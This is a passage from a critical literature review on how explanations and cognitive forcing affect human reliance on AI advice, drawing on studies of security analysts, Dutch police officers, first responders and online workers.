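| Tier and work | Interviewed | Stated preference | Proposed screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: sorts incoming alerts | 9 | Short summary, matches with known signs of attack, next steps | Threat score of 91/100, known malicious sender domain, advice to isolate the device |
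| 2: investigates escalated alerts | 11 | An account of causes that links alerts together | Timeline, importance of the affected device, grounds for detection |
| 3: hunts for hidden attackers, does forensics | 4 | How the model works, how uncertain it is, how it behaves over time | Feature weights, model type and training data, attack classification |

Only four participants were in tier 3, too few to be a strong basis for a screen design. Experience may also explain some of the difference. Several participants with more than three years in the job had little use for step-by-step guidance but thought it would help newcomers.

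The proposal, CORTEX, would start with a brief explanation and show more detail on request. It would adjust the amount of detail to the analyst's tier, the severity of the alert and the stage of the investigation. It would also record which panels each analyst opens and change the default view to match. The design fits what participants said, and a tier-1 analyst with hundreds of alerts can't read a page about each.

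Giving tier-1 analysts the least evidence is risky, however, because they decide whether anyone else sees the alert. If one of them wrongly dismisses it, no one will see the timeline or the feature weights. And if analysts skip the evidence because they are tired, a system that learns from their clicks will make it harder to find. A safer version might always show a minimum, such as one checkable fact that supports the alert and one that counts against it, and let the system vary only the rest.

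The manuscript reports an average triage time of 3.3 minutes with CORTEX and 4.1 with basic explanations, and 18% lower mental workload with CORTEX. It also reports that analysts' trust matched the model's confidence 82% of the time, up from 64%, but this measure counts it as a success when an analyst trusts a confident model that is wrong. All these figures appear in a box among suggestions for future evaluation. The manuscript doesn't give the number of participants or describe how the team ran the comparison, so the results don't give a buyer a useful test of the proposal.

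The team also argues for restraint with a curve on which trust rises with the amount of explanation, peaks, and then falls when there is too much detail, but the supporting data do not show the fall. The 20 scores printed in the manuscript, each out of 10, average 4.75 for low complexity, 6.5 for medium and 8.3 for high. The researchers derived the scores from what analysts said, and several of the "high" entries praise clear next steps, which are not very complex. Analysts may well be right that too much detail slows them down, but the evidence for this comes from their remarks rather than the curve.

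### Explanations as work, and as cover

Explanations also take time to read and verify, which Singh and Mulgund (2025) call "explanation load" in *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification with AI Under Infobesity*. They interviewed twelve threat analysts, detection engineers and heads of security about working with more information than they could handle ("infobesity"). They conclude that explanations shift mental effort without removing it. AI tools that summarise and rank alerts leave staff with less raw data to read, but staff then have to interpret confidence scores, highlighted features and records of where the data came from.

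They also found that whether people override the AI depends partly on the scrutiny they expect afterwards. Suppose the night-shift analyst thinks an alert scored 0.87 is harmless. If she dismisses it and is wrong, her manager will ask why she ignored the system. If she locks the account unnecessarily, an engineer loses an hour, but she can point to the explanation on screen to justify her decision. She therefore has a reason to follow the advice even when she doubts it. A good explanation can also give her grounds to disagree, by showing that the model relied on something irrelevant.

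Senior staff interviewed by Rastogi and colleagues wanted explanations they could reproduce for legal reports and briefings, with a record of which version of the model produced them and when. Such a record is useful, but it shows what was on the screen, not whether the analyst read it, even if every decision has an explanation attached.

### Police staff

The police findings are less detailed. Herrewijnen and colleagues (2024), in *Requirements and Attitudes towards Explainable AI in Law Enforcement*, worked with Dutch police employees who use a text classifier, a program that sorts documents by content. They cared a great deal about whether an explanation was usable and useful, and less about whether it was interpretable or understandable. This resembles the tier-1 analysts' preference for next steps. The finding carries some weight because the police employees used the tool they were asked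 about, while many of the security staff surveyed had little or no experience with explanation methods.

This result complicates the expectation that explanations will make police use of AI accountable. An officer may find an explanation useful because it points to the right paragraph of a long statement, without learning why the classifier selected that document over another. *Fundamental considerations for the use of explainable AI in law enforcement* (2025), a paper from the European police agency Europol, argues that requirements differ strongly between uses and between the people involved, from officers to those affected by a decision. A suspect who wants to contest a decision needs to know why the classifier selected a document, which the Dutch employees valued less.

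Not all police officers welcome such systems. *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement* (2025) contrasts the positive attitudes in the Dutch study with the mixed views that Dempsey and colleagues found among officers in 2023. The Netherlands Police helped fund Herrewijnen and colleagues, but that alone is no reason to think the answers were wrong.

### Trading accuracy for an explanation

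Rastogi and colleagues report that their participants would accept a less accurate system if its explanations were better, provided they seemed relevant and had evidence behind them. The direct support for this comes from one analyst, who said that extra information that was 60% accurate could still save time in about 60% of cases, and that staff would learn from experience which cases those were. The analyst was talking about the accuracy of the added information, and did not have to choose between two detectors. Staff can also learn this only if they find out when the information was wrong, and an analyst who dismisses a real break-in may not hear about it for months, if ever.

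In the earlier interviews, by contrast, most of the practitioners who spoke to Mink and colleagues regarded a tool's effectiveness as a key factor in whether they would adopt it, and they saw false alarms as an overwhelming problem. Eriksson and Grov suggest that a model with more false alerts might sometimes be preferable if its alerts are easier to understand, but this is their own argument and they did not test it.

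Suppose one detector is right 95% of the time but gives no explanations, and another is right 90% of the time and explains its alerts. Over 1,000 alerts, the first makes 50 mistakes and the second makes 100. If the analyst catches none of the first detector's mistakes, the second is better only if its explanations help her catch more than 50 of its mistakes. She needs to catch still more if the explanations also lead her to reject some correct advice. The explanations might help that much, but we can't assume so just because analysts say they would like the second detector.

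In *First Responders' Perceptions of Semantic Information for Situational Awareness*, Ruan, Betta and colleagues (2025) surveyed 22 first responders in eight countries, including firefighters, medics and commanders, about robots that label what they detect, such as a victim, a gas tank or a blocked path. On average, respondents said they would need the labels to be 74.6% accurate to trust them and 67.8% accurate to find them useful. Ruan and colleagues conclude that responders would use information they do not fully trust. This makes sense if a label is a reason to go and look, since a robot that is often wrong about victims can still help a crew decide which room to search first.

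The thresholds are less precise than their decimals suggest, because only 20 people gave a number and a few of them set a higher threshold for usefulness than for trust. Accuracy also means little unless it is clear which errors count. If 5 of 100 rooms contain a victim, a robot that reports every room as empty misses every victim but is still 95% accurate, well above both thresholds.

The two respondents who declined to give a number may have given the better answers. One said they would accept any accuracy as long as responders knew how reliable the information was, which amounts to asking for a good confidence display. The other said the requirement depended on the occasion.

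Differences between roles were smaller here than among security analysts. Ratings of the technology varied little by role and more by experience, and responders with over ten years in the field were the most positive. Juniors and seniors both wanted information about hazards, but juniors also wanted locations and distances, while seniors wanted the wider situation, such as the nearest medical centre. With about six juniors in the sample, these differences could easily be due to chance. Ruan and colleagues also recruited through their own professional contacts, and most respondents already had favourable views of robots.

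### Why a stated preference is weak evidence about behaviour

Operators' interview answers can differ from what they do on shift. A participant who has half an hour to consider one explanation can honestly say that she would check the sender's domain, then fail to do it at five in the morning with 60 alerts waiting. She may also not want to admit how often she closes an alert unread. Mink and colleagues list this second problem, social desirability bias, among the limits of their study, and tried to reduce it by asking neutral questions and inviting participants to argue the opposite view.

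People can't report mistakes they never noticed, as with the misread cards in the ambulance prototype. An analyst who accepted a wrong "harmless" label may remember the explanation as saving her time, and asking more analysts would not correct the error.

Features that people like may also make them check less. Recommended next steps were among the most popular items in the interviews by Rastogi and colleagues, and one analyst said they reduced panic. A recommendation such as "Lock the account" relieves the analyst of a hard decision, but it doesn't prompt her to find out whether the engineer is travelling, and its clarity makes it easier to follow even if it is wrong. An experiment is needed to find out whether this happens. For example, Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2026), in *You Know Why, but Still Rely*, studied how explanations affect both trust and performance in cybersecurity decisions.

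Interviews are stronger evidence about things operators know firsthand. When several analysts say their tools don't show which machines matter to the business, or that they have to work out themselves whether two alerts belong to the same attack, there is little reason to doubt them, and a developer can check what they say by looking at the screen.

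## General laboratory experiments on making people check an AI's advice

Most laboratory research on checking AI advice uses online workers and tasks that need no training, such as judging reviews or solving mazes. With these tasks, the experimenter knows the right answer, decides when the AI will be wrong, and can show an explanation to only some participants, which would be hard in a control room.

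### Why an explanation can make people check less

Researchers hoped that explanations would help people notice bad advice, because users would reject an answer if the AI's reason for it made no sense. This works only if they make the effort to read the reason and think about it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suggest that people instead form a general impression of how competent the AI is and rely on that. The mere presence of an explanation can improve that impression. An analyst who sees four neat bars beside every alert may conclude that the system is competent without asking whether the bars make sense for the current alert.

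Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in earlier experiments where explanations improved people's accuracy, the AI was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made them follow it more would have looked like an improvement. They therefore ran studies with 1,626 online workers in which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right 84% of the time on the reviews and 65% on the logic questions. Everyone who had its help saw its recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

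On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, compared with 89% for people who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% for people who also saw highlighted words explaining the AI's answer. The AI's help improved accuracy, but the explanation added no measurable benefit, and the results were the same on the other two tasks. For the beer reviews and the logic questions, the average hid two opposite effects, because explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on the book reviews, people who saw this explanation did better when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that these mistakes were easy to spot, and that people became more careful after seeing a few obvious ones.

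They also tried showing the case for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in the unsure cases, as intended, but their accuracy did not improve measurably. A person who doubts the AI still has to find the right answer. Explanations chosen by a human expert for the reviews did no better than those generated by software.

The experiment does not establish that people took explanations as a sign of competence. For the logic questions, the researchers wrote a plausible argument for every answer they might have to explain, including wrong ones, so some participants may have read the argument carefully and found it convincing. This matters in practice because making people read more closely could help those who skim but would do little for those misled by a good argument.

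### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that over-reliance is not inevitable, because people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, though not necessarily consciously. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance when checking with it takes much less effort than doing the task unaided. In many earlier experiments, explanations did not save that much effort. A beer review is easy to judge without help, and following a written argument about a logic question takes about as much effort as working on the question.

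In five studies, 731 online workers had to find the correct exit from a maze with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested one, usually with 80% accuracy. In some conditions, the screen also highlighted the AI's path to that exit, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no measurable difference to over-reliance on the AI. In large mazes, which are tedious to solve by hand, it reduced over-reliance and raised workers' accuracy.

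People followed wrong advice more often when they read the same path in words ("left, up, right") than when they saw it highlighted, and about as often as when they had no explanation. In a small exploratory study, the path changed colour after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. People also over-relied less when a correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent.

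In its simplest form, the argument is that checking is worthwhile if

$$p \times V > c$$

where *p* is the chance that the AI is wrong, *V* is the value of correcting the error, and *c* is the cost of checking. If the AI errs in one maze out of five, a check that always finds the right exit is worth 10 cents at the higher rate and a fifth of a cent at the lower. What counts is the user's own estimate of *p*. A clear explanation can therefore lower *c* by making an error visible, and also lower *p* in the user's mind by making the system look competent. The two accounts of over-reliance are compatible, and which effect is larger probably depends on the explanation.

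Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that their maze explanations were unusually good. People could see that a path was wrong if it went through a wall, but a SHAP chart has no such visible sign of error. The bar "failed logins +0.41" looks the same whether the alert was caused by an attack or by an engineer who forgot his password. The Coast Guard prototype's links from summary to transcript are more like the maze explanations, because users can check the summary against the transcript.

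### Answering first, waiting and asking

Cognitive forcing makes it harder to accept advice without thinking. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt a doctor who is about to settle on the first diagnosis that comes to mind. Buçinca and colleagues adapted it to AI advice in three ways.

The answer-first version follows the same steps as the experiments behind the two reliance ratios. The night-shift analyst would record her own decision before seeing the AI's score and explanation, and could then change her mind. If her decision conflicted with the AI's score, she would have a reason to find out why.

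With a timed delay, she would see the alert and a message that the AI was still processing it. The delay in the experiment was 30 seconds. Ideally, she would form her own view while waiting and then test the explanation against it, but the delay would not force her to do so. With advice on request, she would get the score and explanation only if she clicked a button. Buçinca and colleagues considered this a light form of forcing, reasoning that people pay more attention to something they have asked for.

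They tested these versions with 199 online workers, who earned $2.50 for about 15 minutes. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Each participant tried two randomly chosen designs, and the AI was wrong on 3 of the 12 scored questions in each design.

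| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Whole decision right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Forcing cut over-reliance in choosing the ingredient from 64% to 48%. For the full decision, which included the replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, people found the right ingredient far less often, even with forcing, than people who had no AI. The three forcing methods did not differ measurably.

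Forcing also failed to raise overall accuracy. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the table implies that when it was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time with plain explanations and about 67% with forcing. Forcing led people to catch more of the AI's errors but also to reject more of its good advice. By these rough estimates, if an AI erred in only 5 of 100 cases, forcing would correct about one more error but lose nearly five right answers. It could still be worthwhile if that one error were a missed break-in.

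### Who dislikes forcing, and who benefits

The evidence that users dislike the designs that help them most is less direct than people often suggest when they cite this experiment. Average ratings of trust and preference were slightly lower with forcing, but neither difference was statistically significant. Participants did rate the forcing designs as more complex. The claim about dislike is based mainly on correlations, since participants who did better on the AI's mistakes tended to trust and like the system less. Catching a system's mistakes is a good reason to trust it less, so the forced step itself may not be what they disliked.

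Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by "need for cognition", or how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Forcing reduced over-reliance on the AI's choice of ingredient from 77% to 57% among those above the median. Among the rest, it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. People who enjoy effortful thinking seemed to benefit more, and they trusted and liked the forcing designs less. But when the AI was wrong, both groups found the right ingredient much more often with forcing (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%), so the benefit was less uneven than the paper's summary suggests.

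A later experiment found no benefit in a task closer to police work. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites the study of 373 people, in which three forcing methods did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The failure was clearest among people with a low need for cognition. One possible reason is that looking again at a picture of a meal can reveal the answer, but rereading a case file does not reveal whether a patient will become violent.

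### A hundred experiments together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did somewhat worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Hedges' *g*, the gap between the two averages in standard deviations, was −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). People working with AI did considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64).

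Neither explaining the AI's advice nor showing its confidence made a significant difference to overall performance. This is compatible with Bansal and colleagues' finding that explanations led people to accept more of the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. The experiments also varied widely, so an average near zero could include some explanations that helped and others that did harm.

When people alone outperformed the AI, combining the two gave better results than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). For example, the AI was right 73% of the time on two tasks. In classifying birds, people alone scored 81% and the combination 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the combination 69%, less than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task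 are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

Two years later, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same collection and argued that most of the experiments had given people no chance to learn. Only 10 of the 74 studies included conditions that told participants the right answer after each case. When people had explanations but no such feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (*g* = 0.30), but its interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48 and it rested on only 24 results. This makes sense, because users can hardly learn which explanations to distrust if they never find out which advice was wrong.

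However, none of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. The experiment by Bansal and colleagues also gives reason to doubt that the explanations were what helped. Participants judged reviews and learned after each answer whether they had been right. Those who saw explanations outperformed both the AI and unaided people, but those who saw only the AI's confidence did equally well.

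### Newer studies and language models

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled experiments only up to mid-2023, before language models became common advisers at work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing on a newer kind of output, plans in which a language model lists the steps it proposes to take. The 214 participants did writing tasks with AI help and reviewed both the plans and the drafts. One group first had to answer questions about the plan's hidden assumptions. Another had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

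The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most and did not increase mental load, but participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful. Combining the two kinds may have been useless or even harmful, which is a reason not to add more forced steps just to be safer. The analyst might be asked, "What does this plan take for granted about where the employee is?" This would direct her to the one fact that could show the advice to be wrong, which a 30-second wait does not do.

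Many recent studies measure only attitudes, so they cannot show whether people catch errors. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies published between January 2023 and June 2025, 20 of them on explanations. Some found that explanations raised trust and reliance, especially heatmaps in difficult visual tasks. Others found more mental load, slower work or no gain in trust. Of the 33 studies, 24 measured trust only by asking participants about it, and only two relied on behaviour alone.

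### From online workers to control rooms

People check an AI's advice more when checking is quick, and this result is the most likely to hold in time-critical work. A dispatcher has even less attention to spare than someone solving a maze, so an explanation she has to study is unlikely to help her during a call. Designers should also expect an interface's popularity not to match its effectiveness, as in the study by Ghosh and colleagues.

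The size of any effect is much less certain. Online workers risk a few cents, whereas an analyst who misses a break-in may lose her job. The bonus experiment suggests that this risk would make her check more carefully. But she also has other alerts waiting, and each check delays them. No experiment described here shows which pressure is stronger. The pooled results suggest that professionals who are better than the AI at their job may also be better at judging when to overrule it. But Buçinca and colleagues point to evidence that even experts making critical decisions use mental shortcuts.

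*Beyond the Black Box*, a paper in *Management Science*, presents a mathematical model of a decision-maker with limited attention who receives imperfect advice. In the model, a small amount of explanation saves mental effort without changing decisions. More explanation reduces over-reliance and improves accuracy, but it also increases under-reliance. Explanation can add the most mental effort when people are short of time, face a complex task and doubt the machine, which is when they most need help. The model also predicts that explanations have a larger effect when less is at stake, so low-stakes experiments may overstate their effect in a control room. These predictions follow from the model's assumptions, and the one about over-reliance conflicts with what Bansal and colleagues observed.

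The forcing methods differ in how well they would suit emergency and security work. A fixed delay is hard to justify when a caller reports a cardiac arrest. In a security centre, 30 seconds on each of 400 alerts would take up 3 hours and 20 minutes of a shift. Answering first might suit a call-taker, who forms a judgement while listening anyway, but an analyst who has to judge every alert before seeing its score loses much of the benefit of machine sorting. Advice on request takes little time, and the Gothenburg ambulance prototype already worked roughly this way, but a busy clinician might never open the overlay and so miss a correct warning.

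Buçinca and colleagues suggest forcing people to think only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision, using the AI's uncertainty as one of the signals. This would save time but miss cases where the AI is confidently wrong, which Bansal and colleagues suspect are particularly hard for people to find. A security centre could also have staff check a random sample of high-confidence alerts, though none of these studies tested that.

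Feedback is harder to provide at work than in a laboratory. Berger and colleagues warn that learning suffers when feedback is late or unreliable, as it may be for an analyst who has dismissed a real attack. Training on old cases with known outcomes could partly make up for this. In her doctoral thesis, *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, Simkute (2024) also argues that explanations should help professionals learn over time, because many find the present ones frustrating and ignore them. She proposes matching the design to the user's expertise, the risk and the time available. Her framework is conceptual, drawing on published research and workshops with interface designers, so the designs still need to be tested.

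The main experiments on forcing and explanations also lasted well under an hour. People who stop to think the first ten times they are forced to answer a question may click through it without thinking after three months of night shifts.

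## Controlled experiments with police officers and security analysts

Professionals often have an opinion about a case before an AI system advises them. An experienced police officer has a fair idea of where robbers flee, and an analyst who has read thousands of suspicious emails quickly forms an impression of the next one. Such opinions could protect them from bad advice or make them reject good advice. Researchers have tested this with police officers and security analysts, but they measured different things.

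### Advice that fits an officer's intuition

For *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) worked with four local departments of the Dutch police, which sent an online survey to about 400 officers. Of these, 124 completed at least one of the three scenarios, giving 294 answers. In the scenarios, offenders had just fled from a burglary, an ATM robbery or a stabbing, and the officer had to help close off the area. A mock AI system, based on one the Dutch police were developing, predicted escape routes and recommended one of two locations.

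Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed officers to learn which location would seem right to them. After an ATM robbery, for example, officers expect the offenders to head for the motorway in a fast car, so one location was at the motorway entrance. The system randomly recommended either this location or the other one. Some officers also saw a one-sentence explanation. The explanation for the motorway was that robbers often flee that way, while the one for the other location was that the suspects could then not escape into the neighbouring town.

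Officers chose a location and rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7. The average ratings were:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Advice fitted intuition | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Advice contradicted intuition | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Officers trusted advice 0.377 points less when it contradicted their intuition (95% confidence interval 0.132 to 0.622, p = .003). They trusted explained advice 0.133 points more than unexplained advice, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = .328). The confidence interval for this difference ran from 0.134 points lower to 0.400 points higher, so explanations may have raised trust as much as agreement with intuition did. The officers who received unexplained advice that matched their intuition happened to trust technology more in general, which may have hidden some of the benefit of explanations. Selten and colleagues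 consider this imbalance too small to matter, and doubt that a small effect of explanations would mean much in practice.

Officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it (coefficient 0.243 in log-odds, p = .045). Each additional point of trust multiplied the odds of following by about 1.28. Based on the regression in the paper's appendix, an officer with a trust rating of 4 would follow the advice about 52% of the time, and one with a rating of 5 about 58%. The trust gap of 0.377 points would therefore change the chance of following by only about two percentage points.

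The abstract states that officers "trust and follow" advice that fits their judgement. The analysis supports this only indirectly, by linking fit to trust and trust to following. The paper does not report how often officers followed each kind of advice, but the regression implies that they followed about 170 of the 294 recommendations. Only 132 recommendations fitted the officers' supposed intuition, so even if officers followed all of these, they must also have followed about 38 of the 162 that contradicted it. The paper's advice to practitioners, that AI systems "do not overturn intuitive professional judgments", is therefore too strong. However, the researchers inferred the intuition from interviews and did not ask each officer for a first choice, so some of those 38 officers may have preferred the unusual location anyway.

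### A task without a right answer

The researchers never decided where the offenders had gone, so neither location was correct, and an officer who overrode the system was neither catching an error nor making one. The experiment therefore tests whether an explanation persuades officers to believe the advice, but it cannot test calibrated reliance, which means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

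None of the advice in the experiment was known to be faulty, which limits what the result for explanations can show. A useful explanation would raise trust in good advice and lower it in bad advice, and the two changes could cancel out in the average. For the same reason, the experiment cannot support Selten and colleagues' conclusion that officers can correct faulty AI systems.

The original design also had a group of officers who chose a location without AI advice. The researchers left this group out of the analysis because it did not test any of their hypotheses. The group's choices could have shown how often officers pick the "intuitive" location unaided, and so how much the advice changed the other officers' choices.

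Selten and colleagues interpret the trust gap as confirmation bias, the tendency to use information selectively when it supports a conclusion one already prefers. But trusting advice more when it agrees with one's own judgement can be perfectly sensible. Suppose an officer's instinct picks the right one of two locations 70% of the time, the system picks it 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance that the system is right is then

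$$\text{when they agree: } \frac{0.8 \times 0.7}{0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3} \approx 90\%$$

$$\text{when they disagree: } \frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 63\%$$

An officer should trust the system more when it agrees with her. When they disagree, the system is still more likely to be right, so she would be biased if she kept her own choice. She would also be biased if she looked for faults only in advice she disliked. The trust ratings don't show whether officers did either.

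The calculation also assumes that the system's errors are independent of the officer's. If the system learned from arrests that officers made on the same instinct, it will repeat their mistakes, and its agreement will be much weaker evidence than the 90% figure implies.

### Patrol hotspots and four measures of trust

*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (Mehrotra, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2025) used a task with right and wrong answers. Participants chose hotspots, the places where police should start patrolling. The researchers recruited 180 online workers with no police experience and 12 retired Dutch officers. They used retired officers because serving officers were hesitant to take part while the EU's AI Act was under discussion. Participants saw the AI's choice with no explanation, a text explanation, a visual one, or both. Each condition had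 45 online workers but only about three officers.

In each of eight rounds, participants read invented investigation notes and chose a hotspot. They then saw the AI's choice and made a final decision. The explanations were much fuller than the single sentences in the escape-route experiment, and included a confidence score, the weight of each factor, the model's uncertainties, whether a similar case existed, and the weather.

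The researchers used four measures of appropriate trust, two of which they called measures of calibrated trust:

- whether participants followed correct advice and rejected incorrect advice;
- whether they correctly judged who was more trustworthy, themselves or the AI, and chose accordingly;
- how often they switched from their own choice to the AI's;
- how often their final choice agreed with the AI's.

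Only the measure of whether people followed correct advice and rejected incorrect advice captures calibrated reliance. Switching and agreement rates show only how much people followed the AI.

No explanation style made a detectable difference to any of the four measures among the lay people. The researchers saw no major differences among the officers either, but with about three officers per condition, they could hardly have detected one. On average, officers chose the right hotspot in four of the eight rounds and lay people in three.

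These scores look poor even compared with simple rules. A participant who always followed the AI's advice would have been right in four rounds, and one who always followed the notes would have been right in five. The researchers had assigned the right answers, since nobody can establish the truly correct patrol location. They had also varied how much location data the AI had, but it was right in two of the four rounds with good data and two of the four with poor data. Knowing that the AI had good data therefore did not help participants decide whether to follow it. The null result may be due as much to this design as to the explanations.

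### Rated useful, with no better decisions

Lay people rated visual and combined explanations as more useful than no explanation (p < .005 for the overall difference between conditions). This is unsurprising, because the comparison group had no explanation to rate. The difference was also small. The paper reports an effect size of 0.2, but its test statistic implies that explanation type accounted for only about 1% of the variation in ratings. The analysis treated 1,440 ratings from 180 people as independent.

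Officers who saw text and visuals together gave an average trust rating of 61 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 41 for the other officers. Mehrotra and colleagues call this increase significant, but they report no statistical test. If the difference is real, it should worry designers, because the officers who saw both did not make measurably better decisions.

Some comments suggest why explanations failed to help. Twelve lay participants wrote that when an explanation was hard to follow, they took the AI's answer because checking it was too much work. One of them read that the military controlled the area, wondered how a police officer could judge such a case, and followed the AI. A retired officer, however, could connect similar information to police work. He found it useful to learn of a military unit on his map because the operation would need the army's cooperation.

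The comments are weaker evidence of confirmation bias. Half of the officers wrote that they followed their own reasoning before looking at the AI's recommendation. Mehrotra and colleagues take this as a sign that officers used the AI to confirm what they already believed. But every officer had to choose a hotspot before seeing the AI's choice, so they may have been describing the procedure.

### When the system itself is biased

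The paper's title comes from one of the retired officers, who wrote that explanations would not help anyone trust a biased system. Another, who started the experiment with trust of 2 out of 10, thought using AI for predictive policing was wrong because nobody can train a system to do policing. They were in a minority, as average trust at the start was 7.2. The objection is relevant to the researchers' question about appropriate trust, although they did not set out to study the ethics of predictive policing.

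A crime prediction system learns from recorded crime, and police record more crime where they patrol more. Mehrotra and colleagues cite research showing how this can send officers back to the same neighbourhoods regardless of how much crime happens there. An explanation might accurately state that historical crime data contributed 45% to a recommendation without showing how much of that data reflects past patrols. A reader could even find the recommendation more convincing because it seems to rest on evidence.

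Operators may also share the bias. If officers already believe that a neighbourhood is dangerous, and the system learned from arrests they made there, they will trust its advice more because it fits their intuition. Selten and colleagues warn that officers will not correct errors that match their own biased judgement. They add that officers may resist a system whose builders have removed the bias, because its advice contradicts what they expect.

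Explanations can still help here in a limited way. The example display in Mehrotra and colleagues' paper lists demographics among the factors behind a prediction, and a reader could ask whether the police should use such data at all. That question is for police management and the courts, since an officer with three minutes to choose a hotspot can only decide whether to follow the advice.

### Four styles of explanation for security alerts

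Security alerts are better suited to testing calibration because experts can usually establish the right answer afterwards. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025), 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security sorted simulated alerts into real threats, harmless anomalies and false positives. Two senior analysts had checked the right answers.

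Each participant saw four alerts with each of four kinds of explanation. The confidence display showed bars and colours. The written rationale was two or three sentences generated by a language model. The counterfactual panel had sliders, where applicable, for trying out changes. The combined style showed a confidence bar and a rationale that participants could click to open. This resembles the layered display that many analysts ask for in interviews.

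| | Confidence display | Written rationale | Counterfactual | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Time per alert | 18.4 s | 16.7 s | 21.2 s | 19.1 s |
| Mental workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust score (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Changed first decision | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

Counterfactuals took the most time and effort, and participants spent an average of 7.2 seconds per alert inspecting them. The combined style had the highest accuracy, but its lead over counterfactuals could be due to chance. The combined style and the plain written rationale both led to about 2.6 correct answers per minute. If the accuracy figures are sound, the combined style is still the better choice when mistakes have serious consequences.

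These figures may not show which explanation an analyst should have. Every participant had both AI and an explanation, so the experiment can compare the four styles but cannot show that any of them improved on the alert alone. The confidence display is closest to a baseline because it gives no reasons. With that display as the baseline, adding a rationale raised accuracy from 65% to 82%, a much larger gain than Bansal and colleagues found with online workers.

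The paper does not report how often the AI was wrong, so higher accuracy may only mean that people agreed with it more, the problem Bansal and colleagues pointed out in earlier experiments. The 23% rate of what Rajhans calls "justified" reversals does not settle this, because it counts any change of mind after reading the explanation, including a change from right to wrong. The experiment evidently recorded first and final decisions, so separating the reversals by whether the AI was right would have given the two reliance ratios.

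The trust scores labelled "trust calibration" in the paper come from a questionnaire about trust in automation, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. People trusted the combined style most, but the scores don't measure whether that trust was justified.

With 24 participants and four alerts per style, each accuracy figure rests on 96 answers, and the best and worst styles differ by about 16 correct answers. Each answer changed a participant's score for a style by 25 percentage points. With ordinary chance variation in the answers, differences of this size would produce an F statistic (the differences between styles relative to the remaining variation) of roughly 3, which is barely significant, but Rajhans reports 18.42. For a value that high, participants would need to have performed far more uniformly than expected, and the paper gives no individual scores that could explain it.

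Rajhans also writes that novices over-trusted the written rationales, but gives no separate results for students and analysts. She works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software, and she describes her guidelines as preliminary because of the small sample. The guidelines are worth testing in a larger trial, but these results are not strong enough for a security centre to base its choice of alert screen on them.

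### Microsoft's trials of AI assistants

Microsoft has run larger experiments on its own products. In *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security*, Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024) tested an assistant based on a language model with 147 security professionals and 149 novices. They randomly assigned participants to work with or without it, so that differences in results were likely to come from the assistant. Participants investigated two simulated attacks, answered multiple-choice questions and wrote a summary of an incident.

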